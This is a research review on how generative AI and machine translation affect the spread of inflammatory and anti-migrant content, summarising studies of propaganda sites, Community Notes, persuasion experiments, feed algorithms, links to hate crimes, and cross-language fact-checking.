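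Detectors of this kind can't reliably separate text that a model invented from text that it translated or polished. Macko and colleagues suggest that some of the flagged posts from 2019 and earlier had been through older translation software. A post that a Frenchman wrote and a chatbot translated into English may therefore be counted as machine-written disinformation. The data end in March 2024, and the share has probably grown since then. Newer models write more like people, so the correction above would need new error rates for later data.

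### A propaganda site before and after AI

A site that switched to AI on a known date gives better evidence of AI's effect on output than a count of machine-written posts, which doesn't show how much the same people would have written without AI. DCWeekly posed as a Washington news outlet but belonged to a Russian-linked influence operation. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it copied articles word for word, largely from the American far-right site The Gateway Pundit and from Russia's RT, changing little but the name of the source. From that day its wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

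After DCWeekly switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues compared the AI period with the busier months before that slowdown, which gives a more cautious estimate than a comparison with the slow months. They acknowledge that something else inside the operation, such as its staff, may have changed at the same time.

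AI raised the output of a site that copied its articles, possibly by giving it more material it could use. Copying already takes almost no effort, but it may have limited the site to sources that shared its slant. A model could rewrite a neutral report from a mainstream outlet to make it hostile to Ukraine or the Democrats, and it could translate Russian state media into English. Leaked fragments also show that the operators had a model score articles for importance, which may have saved them the work of choosing.

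The evidence that the range of topics widened is weaker. Wack and colleagues used software to estimate the mix of topics in each article and calculated its entropy, which is zero for a single topic and rises as an article mixes several. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures the mix within each article, so a site with a hundred single-topic articles on a hundred different subjects would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of breadth. Separate scores for attention to guns and crime also rose, from 0.29 to 0.69 and from 0.61 to 0.83 on a scale to 1, and the increases remained after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Fox News had become a main source, and its choice of stories may account for part of these increases.

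Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the site switched to AI and ten published after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the author's main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Because the older articles were copied from other outlets, the results suggest that the AI versions performed comparably to established propaganda. With only twenty articles, however, the study could have missed a modest difference.

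The study has no figures for readership. The DCWeekly stories that spread widely were ones its operators had invented about Ukraine. One claimed that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated it on social media. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper. AI clearly increased the site's output, but this evidence doesn't show whether it increased the site's reach.

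### Whether AI-made posts go further

Community Notes lets users of X attach corrections to posts. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined all 82,076 posts that had received a note other users rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify the posts whose notes said they contained AI-generated material, and found 6,024, or 7.3 per cent.

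On average, the AI posts drew 40 per cent more impressions, 17 per cent more reposts and 48 per cent more likes than the other misleading posts. They also contained more pictures and videos, came from accounts with fewer followers, and were more often about entertainment (19 per cent, against 10 per cent of the rest). In a regression controlling for topic, tone, media, the account's following and several other traits, the differences shrank to 12 per cent for impressions, 16 per cent for reposts and 19 per cent for likes.

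Neither set of figures exactly measures the effect of AI. The 40 per cent includes differences between authors and subjects that are unrelated to the software. The 12 per cent may omit part of the software's effect, because some people can illustrate a post only by using AI, and the regression compares their posts only with others that have pictures.

Both figures may also be too high because a post enters the data only after someone notices that it is misleading and writes a note. If more people have to see a synthetic image before one of them recognises it, flagged AI posts will have more views for that reason alone. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), a later study of the same system, found that the median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-made videos and 9.1 hours for real videos with false captions.

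Chrysidis and colleagues studied about 152,000 image and video posts that were flagged as misleading in notes written up to January 2026. They found AI-made material in 16.3 per cent of the image posts and 12.8 per cent of the video posts. Most of the posts used real material with a misleading caption (60.2 per cent of image posts and 75.6 per cent of video posts). In a manual check of 600 posts, 87 to 95 per cent of the labels matched, depending on the category.

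They measured reach by comparing a category's share of the most popular posts with its share of all posts:

V = (share of the category among the top 1 per cent) / (share of the category among all flagged posts).

V averaged 1.56 for AI-made images, 1.25 for AI-made videos and slightly below 1 for miscaptioned material. If AI-made images are 16.3 per cent of the total, a V of 1.56 means that they make up about a quarter of the top 1 per cent. That top group contains only about 20 images a month, so the results vary a lot from month to month, but AI-made images were over-represented in most months.

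This supports the earlier result, though both studies share the weaknesses of Community Notes. V also adds up reposts, likes and replies, and likes dominate the total, with about seven for every repost in Drolsbach and colleagues' data. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made posts did best on likes, while miscaptioned ones drew more reposts and replies relative to their likes. A repost puts the material in front of another person's followers, so the AI advantage in carrying a story to new readers is probably smaller than V suggests. Replies matter too, because X's code prioritizes conversation.

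The two studies seem to show that AI's share of misleading images has grown fast. Drolsbach and colleagues' percentages imply that about 9 per cent of images flagged up to January 2025 were AI-made, compared with 16.3 per cent in the later study. But Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of notes on synthetic images never mention AI explicitly. If the earlier study missed that many, its figure should have been about 15 per cent. The later study's monthly series is better evidence of growth because it uses one method throughout. It shows that the number of flagged AI-made posts rose steadily and jumped after the release of new image and video tools.

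*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports a link in the same direction for text. People who write with AI may also post more and care more about their audience, which would produce such a link even if AI had no effect.

None of these comparisons isolates inflammatory posts, and much AI-made misinformation is fairly harmless. Drolsbach and colleagues' classification model rated 77 per cent of AI-made posts as hard to believe, against 62 per cent of other misleading posts, and fewer of the AI-made ones were negative in tone. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that raised the possibility that AI was involved. The fact-checkers were certain of AI's role in only 33. The researchers judged that 46 of the 112 claims could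 contribute to a specific harm, such as unrest or abuse, and that the other 66 had little or no such potential, in 24 cases because too few people had believed the claim. These are judgements about possible harm, and the articles cover only claims that fact-checkers thought worth writing about.

### AI images of migration

*Generative AI and the German Far Right* (Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a report for ISD, gives the fullest account of AI-made material against migrants. It draws on 883 AI-made posts gathered from 92 accounts between April 2023 and November 2024. The analysts searched by hand and aimed for about 200 posts on each platform, so the total doesn't measure how common such posts are. The report does measure this for the main accounts of the far-right party AfD. Between May and October 2024, 23 per cent of their posts on X contained AI-made material, as did 19 per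 cent on Instagram and 17 per cent on Facebook. The analysts identified such material partly by deformed hands, garbled lettering and glossy skin. They noticed these signs becoming rarer over the period, so they think the true level was higher.

Attacks on migrants made up 28 per cent of the 883 posts. Those that portrayed migrants as criminals averaged more than 5,100 likes on Instagram. Whether AI increased the number of likes cannot be determined without the average for similar AfD posts that used photographs. The AI-made "influencers", fictional young women who praise the party, had little success, and their posts rarely drew more than ten comments.

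Some of the German images illustrate a particular case. An AfD post about a Syrian who had allegedly collected €13,000 a month in benefits showed an invented man grinning over a stack of cash. Deutschland Kurier, a newspaper close to the party, regularly used AI images with its reports of alleged crimes by foreigners, for which it may have had no photographs of the suspects. Other images, such as those in a music video where Muslim children train to stab people, depict a general fear rather than an event. One AfD post falls between the two, placing an invented, stern-looking man of colour beside a statement by Berlin's police chief about statistics on knife violence.

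The AI-generated videos of European cities "in 2050" appeal entirely to general fear. *European far-right figures exploit AI videos to fuel racist, anti-Islam sentiment online*, a report by the news agency AFP published by TRT World, describes one in which Big Ben smoulders above rubble and crowds in Islamic dress. Tommy Robinson's repost drew more than half a million views. Silvia Sardone, an Italian member of the European Parliament, posted a similar video of Milan, and the Dutch Party for Freedom made one of the Netherlands for an election campaign. The London video's pseudonymous creator sells courses that recommend conspiracy theories as a way to attract clicks.

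Foreigners can follow an AI-generated video of Big Ben in ruins without the translation and explanation that a story about a stabbing needs, and anyone can adapt the video to another country by swapping in another famous building. Such videos may be the biggest change generative AI has made to the spread of hostile stories across borders, because depicting a convincing city in ruins used to take a film studio or a skilled artist. They rarely fit into counts of false claims, because they contain no incident to reframe and no fact to correct. They may not deceive anyone either. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India (not the article on DCWeekly with the same title), found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they wanted to persuade people and avoid legal trouble.

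### Pages run from abroad for money

Foreigners with no stake in a country's politics also make such images. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups that posed as British patriots and were run from Sri Lanka. Together they had 1.6 million followers and members, though this total must count some people more than once, and some pages were old ones under new names, including one that had belonged to a Mexican church. According to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026), the operator, Geeth Sooriyapura, said he targeted old people because they are the ones who dislike immigrants. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that he claimed to have earned 300,000 US dollars from Facebook pages.

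Sooriyapura also sells a course on how to do this, so he has a financial interest in his claim to students that AI-made videos go viral up to ten times faster than other material. The network's own results are mixed. Its most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, showed a real event, the anti-migrant rally that Robinson led in London in September 2025. Its most popular AI image, of soldiers at the Cliffs of Dover, drew 123,000 likes. That must have put it among the network's six most-liked posts, since the seventh had 85,000. The image illustrates a general fear of migrants crossing the Channel. Other AI images were closer to current events, showing marchers with placards at a time when real marches were taking place, but the crowds in them didn't exist.

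The pages found an audience even though they were full of mistakes such as "fallow" for "follow". A picture needs only a few words of English, so image software may help foreigners reach readers whose language they write badly. Such pages persisted after the exposure. In May 2026, Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* reported that the BBC had traced "Great British People", a page supposedly based in Yorkshire, to somebody in Sri Lanka.

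A larger network targets Americans. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US research group, found at least 500 Facebook pages with 2.8 million followers and 39 websites that posed as American news outlets. The pages mixed death hoaxes and celebrity gossip with attacks on Muslim politicians, and sent readers to sites that earn money from Google adverts. Facebook discloses administrators' locations for 119 of the pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. The operators created 242 of the 500 pages in 2026. This business can run without AI, because a sensational headline is enough to get people to click. But when the profit on each click is tiny, any tool that makes posts cheaper to produce makes more pages worth running.

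### Whether supply was ever the bottleneck

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that generative AI would change little because demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already abundant, free and mostly unread, and the small group who wanted them, people with low trust in institutions or strong party loyalties, could easily find them. Attention is also finite, so a million extra posts can't all gain readers. Better quality would matter little because most people see mainly mainstream news. The three researchers estimated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. They saw the cost of reaching people as the remaining constraint. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the large effects many had predicted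 did not occur.

DCWeekly more than doubled its output, but the stories that spread were the ones its operators had invented. AI-made posts on X have an advantage of perhaps 12 to 40 per cent over other misleading posts, though this figure does not compare them with reliable news. Old footage with a new caption remains more common than synthetic content. People who want reach also still pay for adverts. Jones's *Revealed* (2026) describes adverts warning of a "Muslim invasion of Europe" that ran in Britain before the 2024 elections and the Southport riots and for two years afterwards. The full study, Jones and Dsouza's *Manufacturing the Great Replacement* (2026), includes French protests and riots among the current events that the campaign exploited.

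Other results fit the argument less well. It treats distribution as the expensive part, but the Sri Lankan pages got most of theirs for free, because Facebook recommends posts that draw reactions and may even pay their authors. Such operators need a steady supply of posts that provoke reactions, which AI provides. The pages gained a large audience within about a year, which suggests that some demand for such posts was unmet, or at least that newcomers could take readers from existing pages.

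The main question is whether AI adds to the misleading images people see or only replaces older material. If AI-made images rise from 9 to 16 per cent of flagged images while people see as many misleading images as before, AI has only displaced crude photo editing and old photographs. The greater supply did matter if people see more misleading images overall. Counts of flagged posts can't settle this, because they also grow when more volunteers write notes. Researchers would need the monthly share of all views on X that went to misleading posts.

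The argument also concerns the average reader over long periods, but a local incident can create a shortage that lasts a few hours. After the Southport murders, before any picture existed, people wanted to see the sort of person they supposed was responsible, and Europe Invasion posted an AI image in less than three hours. An old photograph could have met that demand, but somebody would have had to find one that suited the story.

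Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media, so they can't rule out a larger effect elsewhere. Later measurements have the same gap. Half the posts in Drolsbach and colleagues' data are in English, and many of the more than 50 other languages have only a handful. Americans, Britons and now Sri Lankans all produce hostile stories in English, so a shortage of them is more likely in languages with few writers online, where nobody has measured it.

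## Experiments and natural experiments on attitudes and violence

A larger supply of inflammatory stories, or a wider audience for them, does harm only if the stories change what people believe or do. Researchers can test effects on beliefs in controlled experiments, where they decide who reads what. They can't run such experiments on violence, so they rely on natural experiments created by chance variation in timing, weather and internet outages.

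### AI-written propaganda and persuasive chatbots

In the best-known early test, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six English-language articles from covert Iranian and Russian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles that made the same points. They asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Of those who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4 per cent agreed, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version. The AI articles therefore had 83 per cent of the originals' effect (19.1 against 23.0 percentage points). When a person improved the prompts and threw out weak drafts, the AI articles did as well as the originals or better.

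The 19-point gain measures the effect of an article on people who had read nothing else about an obscure claim. They heard no counterarguments, and the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards. The experiment shows that AI could match propaganda at a lower cost, but not that it made propaganda more effective.

Later experiments mostly used conversations instead of articles. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed 12,988 people online in August 2025. Some of them chatted with one of four leading models of the time, which argued for immigration or against the minimum wage. On yes-or-no outcomes, the chatbots had an average effect of 0.203 scale points, about 50% larger than the 0.135 for human persuasion. However, the models argued in favour of immigration, and a chatbot might do better or worse at stirring up hostility. The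 finding in the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is more relevant to that question.

A chat also differs from a post in a feed, which has one chance to persuade each reader. Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training or prompting a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger did, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group found that larger models brought diminishing gains in persuasion when each person read a single message. Newer models may therefore help someone who runs chatbots more than someone who writes captions about a stabbing.

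These experiments measure different outcomes, some of them far removed from behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined changes in attitude, intentions to act, support for policies and even readers' ratings of how effective a message was. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer to measuring behaviour.

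*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of exposure changed views very little. This is the strongest reason for caution about the other results, such as the 19-point jump after one article. Both findings can be true, because in ordinary life people skim, forget, and hear the other side from friends and the news.

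If so, the number of readers may matter more than the quality of the writing, as the title of another study, *For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness* (2025), suggests. If a post changes the views of one reader in a thousand, doubling its audience would add as many converts as doubling its effect on each reader, and would probably be easier. Automatic translation, which brings in new readers, would then matter more than AI that polishes the text.

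### Readers of translated text

No published experiment appears to have compared people's attitudes after they read native and machine-translated versions of the same inflammatory post. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) comes close, but it studied the text rather than readers' responses. One model wrote persuasive text in 15 languages besides English, and another judged its style.

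More is known about trust. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), a review, notes that people can judge identical translations differently depending on whether they are labeled as machine-made. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) tested Spanish and Chinese speakers and found that readers trusted the AI translations too much. The Spanish speakers were less inclined to trust them than the Chinese speakers were, and taking part in the experiment moved the two groups' opinions of ChatGPT in opposite directions. Results from one language community may therefore not hold in another, including those from the planned experiment on translated pro-Trump posts, whose participants would all be Korean.

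Readers may also trust a text more just because models have reworked it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed a text about artificial sweeteners to one another about a hundred times. Readers' average trust rose from 3.56 to 4.30 for a cautiously worded text and from 3.19 to 4.36 for a confidently worded one, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. A translated post goes through one model once, so any gain in trust should be much smaller, and the sweetener result suggests that it might not change what readers do.

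*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their* (2026) found that an AI persuaded people equally well whatever country they thought it came from. The topics did not involve relations between the two countries, though, and the study notes that people might resist more when the foreign persuader's country stands to gain. That would apply to a Russian post about Ukraine, but probably not to a Polish post about a stabbing in Poland.

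### Changing the feed on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users of X to stay on one of two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. One feed showed posts from accounts the users followed, newest first. The other, the algorithmic "For you" feed, added posts from accounts they didn't follow and reordered everything. The researchers surveyed 4,965 of the users at the end.

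About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before. The table compares those who stayed on it with those who had to switch to the algorithm.

| People who began on the chronological feed | Stayed | Switched to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities that match Republican ones, such as immigration and crime (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Consider the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
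| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

On all the questions about policy and current news combined, the switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not change which party they supported or how much they disliked the other party.

Among the 76 per cent who began on the algorithmic feed, turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and Gauthier and colleagues think this explains the result, because users kept seeing those activists' posts after it was turned off. The share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not.

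If translation works the same way, its effect could outlast the feature. A German who follows a Polish activist after seeing a translated post would keep getting that activist's posts if the feature were turned off, though in Polish. Le Pogam's reported 40,000 new followers in two weeks would then matter more than the views of any one post.

One objection is that people who choose a chronological feed are unusual, since those in the study were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the sample to allow for such traits, but they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a wish for control. The finding on followed accounts is based on follower data for only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed, so a gap of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. The experiment also took place in the United States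 in 2023, long before X translated posts automatically, so it tested X's recommendations without translation.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) isolated the effect of hostile posts by moving posts that expressed animosity towards political opponents up or down in people's feeds on X. Seeing more of them raised anger by 5.1 points and seeing fewer lowered it by 5.1 while people were using the feed, but the effect on emotions had gone by the survey afterwards. The reranking also changed how people felt about the opposing party, whereas Gauthier and colleagues' comparison of whole feeds found no such change. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, contrary to the common belief that anger keeps people scrolling.

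### Attacks abroad and attitudes at home

People reacted to violence in other countries long before automatic translation. On 12 October 2002, bombs killed 202 people, many of them foreign tourists, on the Indonesian island of Bali while interviewers for the European Social Survey were at work across Europe. Joscha Legewie recognized this as a natural experiment, a situation in which events divide people into groups much as a researcher would. The interview schedule had nothing to do with the bombing, so people questioned just before and just after it should have been alike except for the news. *Terrorist Events and Attitudes toward Immigrants* (2013) compared their answers about immigrants in 65 regions of nine countries.

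The bombing hardened attitudes in some places but had no clear effect in others, and how long the reaction lasted also varied. Legewie attributes these differences to economic conditions, the size of the immigrant population and people's personal contact with immigrants. Results were similar for the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

The main weakness is that interview dates aren't random. Interviewers may reach retired people on the first visit but busy workers only on the fourth. Suppose 50 per cent of retired people and 40 per cent of workers want less immigration. If retired people make up 60 per cent of the early interviews and 30 per cent of the late ones, the overall share falls from 46 to 43 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind. That fall would hide a real three-point rise in the share who want less immigration. Researchers can adjust for age and work, but not for everything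 that makes a person hard to reach.

Later studies of other attacks disagree. Some found no effect, others warmer feelings towards minorities or more trust in institutions. Giani argues that jihadist attacks, particularly nearby ones, make people averse to risk but do not make them want to retaliate. Bove, Di Leo and colleagues (2025), in *Terrorism, Perpetrators and Polarization*, found that an attack can either increase hostility between parties or temporarily unite people, depending on who committed it and how people interpret it.

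That last result matters for reframing, because activists who retell a foreign crime are trying to influence how people interpret it. But none of these studies separates the effect of an event from the effect of its retelling. The Bali bombing was on the evening news across Europe, so comparing attitudes before and after it measures the combined effect of the bombing and its coverage. Most people would hear about a stabbing in a small foreign town only if someone spread the news, so a researcher would need to compare two groups that differ only in whether the story reached them.

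### Online hostility and attacks on refugees

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz looked for such a difference in broken internet connections. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017, from vandalism to arson and assault. They measured hostility by counting posts that mentioned refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, and each town's exposure by the number of residents active on that page. Leaving out some control variables, their model is

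attacks = β × (local AfD-page users) × (refugee posts that week) + the town's usual level + the week's national level,

with attacks and users both scaled to size. The last two terms remove lasting differences between towns and any news that affects the whole country. What remains is whether attacks rise more in towns with many AfD-page users when the page is full of posts about refugees.

Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on asylum seekers rose more in towns with more users when posting was heavy. In a week with about 123 more posts than a quiet one, a town with 2.9 more users per 10,000 inhabitants than another had an extra 0.013 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers. The average is about 0.038, so they put the increase at 35 per cent. The AfD's share of the vote did not have the same relationship with attacks, so the number of users per inhabitant seems to capture more than local support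 for the party.

The link between posts and attacks could still arise because people who join such pages may live in towns that react more violently to any news. Müller and Schwarz used internet outages to test this. If social media spreads hostility, the link should disappear in towns that lose their connection and persist elsewhere. They identified 313 cases in which a town had a severe internet outage in a given week. In those weeks the link vanished, and attacks were 70 per cent lower than average. Eight major Facebook outages, which affected the whole country, also weakened the link.

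The outage result depends on very few attacks. The study covers 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks, and the average municipality had about 0.007 incidents a week, so 313 municipality-weeks would normally contain only about two. A 70 per cent drop from two means one or two fewer attacks. Dividing by the number of asylum seekers also gives a single attack in a small town great weight. To check whether luck could explain the result, Müller and Schwarz generated 500 sets of random outages, and 97 per cent of them produced a weaker effect than the real ones.

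An internet outage also cuts off other services, including messaging apps that people might use to arrange an attack. To address this, Müller and Schwarz accounted for social media use and found no separate effect in places with high general internet use. They also stress that social media can spread hatred that has other causes, but doesn't create such crimes out of nothing.

A later study, *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes* (Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís, 2026), used differences in the weather to examine 475 protests by the anti-Islam movement PEGIDA and its offshoots between 2015 and 2020. Organisers had fixed most dates weeks ahead, so the weather on the day was down to chance. Pleasant weather drew larger crowds and more coverage, and raised the probability of a hate crime in that municipality in the following days by 8.6 percentage points. Pleasant weather without a protest did not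 raise hate crime, so the increase was not simply due to people being outdoors.

Hate crimes also rose in towns that had no protest if Twitter users there had earlier retweeted posts about PEGIDA from the protest town. General Twitter contact with the protest town made no difference, nor did geographic proximity. This is the closest published parallel to violence that follows when bridge accounts carry a story from one place to another. However, it all happened in one country and one language, and the towns with these retweet ties already had people receptive to PEGIDA.

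Newspapers also spread the effect, though weakly. When a town's exposure to coverage of the protests rose by one standard deviation, the probability of a local hate crime rose by 0.04 percentage points. The same increase in exposure to coverage of counter-protests lowered it by 0.02 points. If exposure to protest coverage rose by one standard deviation in all of Germany's roughly 10,000 municipalities in the same week, about four more of them would see a hate crime.

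These studies disagree about who commits the extra crimes. Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís found that lone offenders with a known extremist past committed most of them. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, studied the effects of a German law that fines platforms for leaving hateful posts online. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure to the AfD's Facebook following, and the fall was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. They concluded that the law had made it harder to organise attacks. Attitudes towards refugees did not change.

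The disagreement matters for foreign stories. If violence depends on organising, people need a time, a place and others to go with, which a post from another country seldom provides. In Belfast, a local group gave the advice to leave phones at home. If violence depends on a few extremists who feel the moment has come, a translated post from anywhere might be enough. Either way, attacks could rise or fall without any change in average attitudes, so researchers who measure only attitudes might miss the harm.

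### The step nobody has measured

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured whether automatic translation changes attitudes or leads to attacks. Gauthier and colleagues studied recommendations without translation, and Müller and Schwarz studied the effects of German posts in German towns. The proposed Korean experiment would test translated posts, but only in a single session with a simulated feed.

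Researchers could run a longer test without X's help, because X lets readers turn translation off one language at a time. They could pay German users to turn it off for languages chosen at random, so that one person would lose Polish and another Portuguese, and then wait for a violent incident that activists retold abroad. If it happened in Poland, users who still had Polish translated would be the treated group, and the rest would be the comparison. A few weeks later, the researchers could survey both groups about what had happened, who was to blame and how they felt about immigrants. A browser extension like the one Gauthier and colleagues used would record which posts people had been shown.

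The comparison would have to include people who read about the incident in German from a local activist, because that is often what would have happened without translation. Ideally, the participants should also be new to X. If following accounts makes effects last, people who had used translation for months might show no change when it was removed, just as switching the algorithm off changed nothing.

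Such a study would need many more people than Gauthier and colleagues had. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups with the usual 80 per cent chance of success, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each. For d = 0.12, the shift from changing the whole feed, that is about 1,100. Translated posts about one foreign incident are a small part of a feed. If they had a quarter of that effect, the study would need about 17,400 people in each group.

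Violence is even harder to study, because nobody can ethically assign it and attacks are rare. Researchers could adapt Müller and Schwarz's method and ask whether attacks after a foreign incident rise more in towns where many people read X in translation, compared with similar incidents before spring 2026. Even if attacks were independent of one another, detecting a 10 per cent increase would take about 1,570 attacks on each side of the comparison. The total of 3,140 is nearly as many as the incidents that Müller and Schwarz had for all of Germany over two years. Because attacks cluster after big events, the number needed would be higher still. Detecting a doubling would take only about two dozen attacks in the comparison group and twice that in the other, so researchers could rule out a very large effect fairly soon.

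## Whether corrections and moderation cross languages too

A translated story should do less harm if a correction reaches the same readers, and software that translates the story can also translate the correction. In practice, corrections cross languages less often than stories do, mainly because people have to write, find or approve them.

### Finding an existing check in another language

When a rumour reaches Poland, someone in Spain may already have debunked it. Finding that earlier fact-check is called claim retrieval. Software turns the new post and every fact-checked claim into vectors, much as Quelle and colleagues did to group claims, and lists the claims closest to the post. A person then decides whether any of the existing fact-checks covers the post.

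Matching posts to fact-checks is harder than grouping fact-checks, because posts rarely state their claims plainly. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025), the report on a public competition in claim retrieval, gives the example of a German post arguing that a turnout below 50 per cent would invalidate the "occupier statute". The matching fact-check reduces this to "Germany is an occupied country", which shares almost no words with the post.

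In the cross-language part of the competition, contestants had to return ten candidates for each of 4,000 posts from a database of 272,447 claims. The organisers scored them by

success@10 = posts with a correct claim among the ten / all posts.

The 5,322 pairs of posts and claims in that test were less varied than its name suggests. In 1,923 of them, both texts were in the same language, because the organisers didn't want contestants to win by ignoring every claim in the post's own language. English was one of the two languages in all but 90 of the remaining 3,399 pairs, and 2,337 pairs linked a Hindi post to an English check. Only two pairs joined German and Polish. A high score would therefore mostly show that software can find English checks for Hindi posts.

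The organisers also supplied an English translation of every text. In earlier tests, two methods that used such translations had beaten a model that compared the languages directly, and one of the two only looked for shared words. In the competition, multilingual models did about as well as translation into English. Machine translation therefore helps fact-checkers as well as propagandists, although an error such as moving an event from Spain to France could also prevent a match.

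Every post in the test had a match, so Success@10 doesn't measure how a tool handles posts whose claims nobody has checked, which fact-checkers face every day. Suppose a newsroom puts 1,000 posts through a tool that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 50 of the posts repeat a claim that somebody has checked. The tool finds matches for 45 of them, but it also returns ten useless suggestions for each of the other 950. About 15 per cent of the links in the original dataset also depended on a picture or video, which text matching can't process.

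If nobody has checked a claim, the software has to judge it from evidence, and it does this badly in every language tested. *FactNet* (2026) trained a model on claims in ten widely used languages and tested it on seven others, using macro F1, which averages performance over the possible verdicts and is 1 for a perfect model.

| Language of the claims | Trained on claims in ten languages | Trained on the same claims, machine-translated |
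|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Indonesian | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Polish | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Vietnamese | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Turkish | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Translating the training data into the target language gave worse results throughout, and the loss was largest in Arabic. Smaller languages rarely appear in such tests. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes another yearly competition, which offered two of its three tasks in Arabic, English, French, German and Spanish and left languages with little data for later.

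Fact-checkers already use some of this research. Erdocia and Walsh report that the news agency AFP and others have built academic detection tools into browser plug-ins with tens of thousands of users. But they also report that the Irish news outlet The Journal and a colleague found the Pravda network's Irish-language site through informal contacts, because nobody was monitoring Irish systematically.

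### How a Community Note becomes visible

Registered contributors on X both write Community Notes and rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In its basic form, the published formula predicts each rating as

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position).

The software infers the positions from past ratings, and they often resemble a left-to-right scale. Suppose the average is 0.4, leniency is zero, and a rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. If only one side likes a note, its mean rating is 0.5, the difference in positions explains the split, and the note's quality is 0.1. If both sides like it, the mean is 1 and the quality is 0.6. X's basic threshold is 0.4, so only the second note appears. The software also pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few ratings, so a good note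 in a language with few raters may stay hidden.

Most notes stay hidden. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9 per cent never collected enough votes for a verdict. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) looked at 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about in spring 2025. Only 4.9 per cent received a note, and raters found 18.8 per cent of those notes helpful. Posts about crime got notes more often than most, but with other traits held equal, the odds of a helpful note were about 29 per cent lower for posts on politics and 37 per cent lower for posts on society. A note on a migrant's alleged crime has to satisfy people who disagree about migration, which may be why accurate notes on such posts fail.

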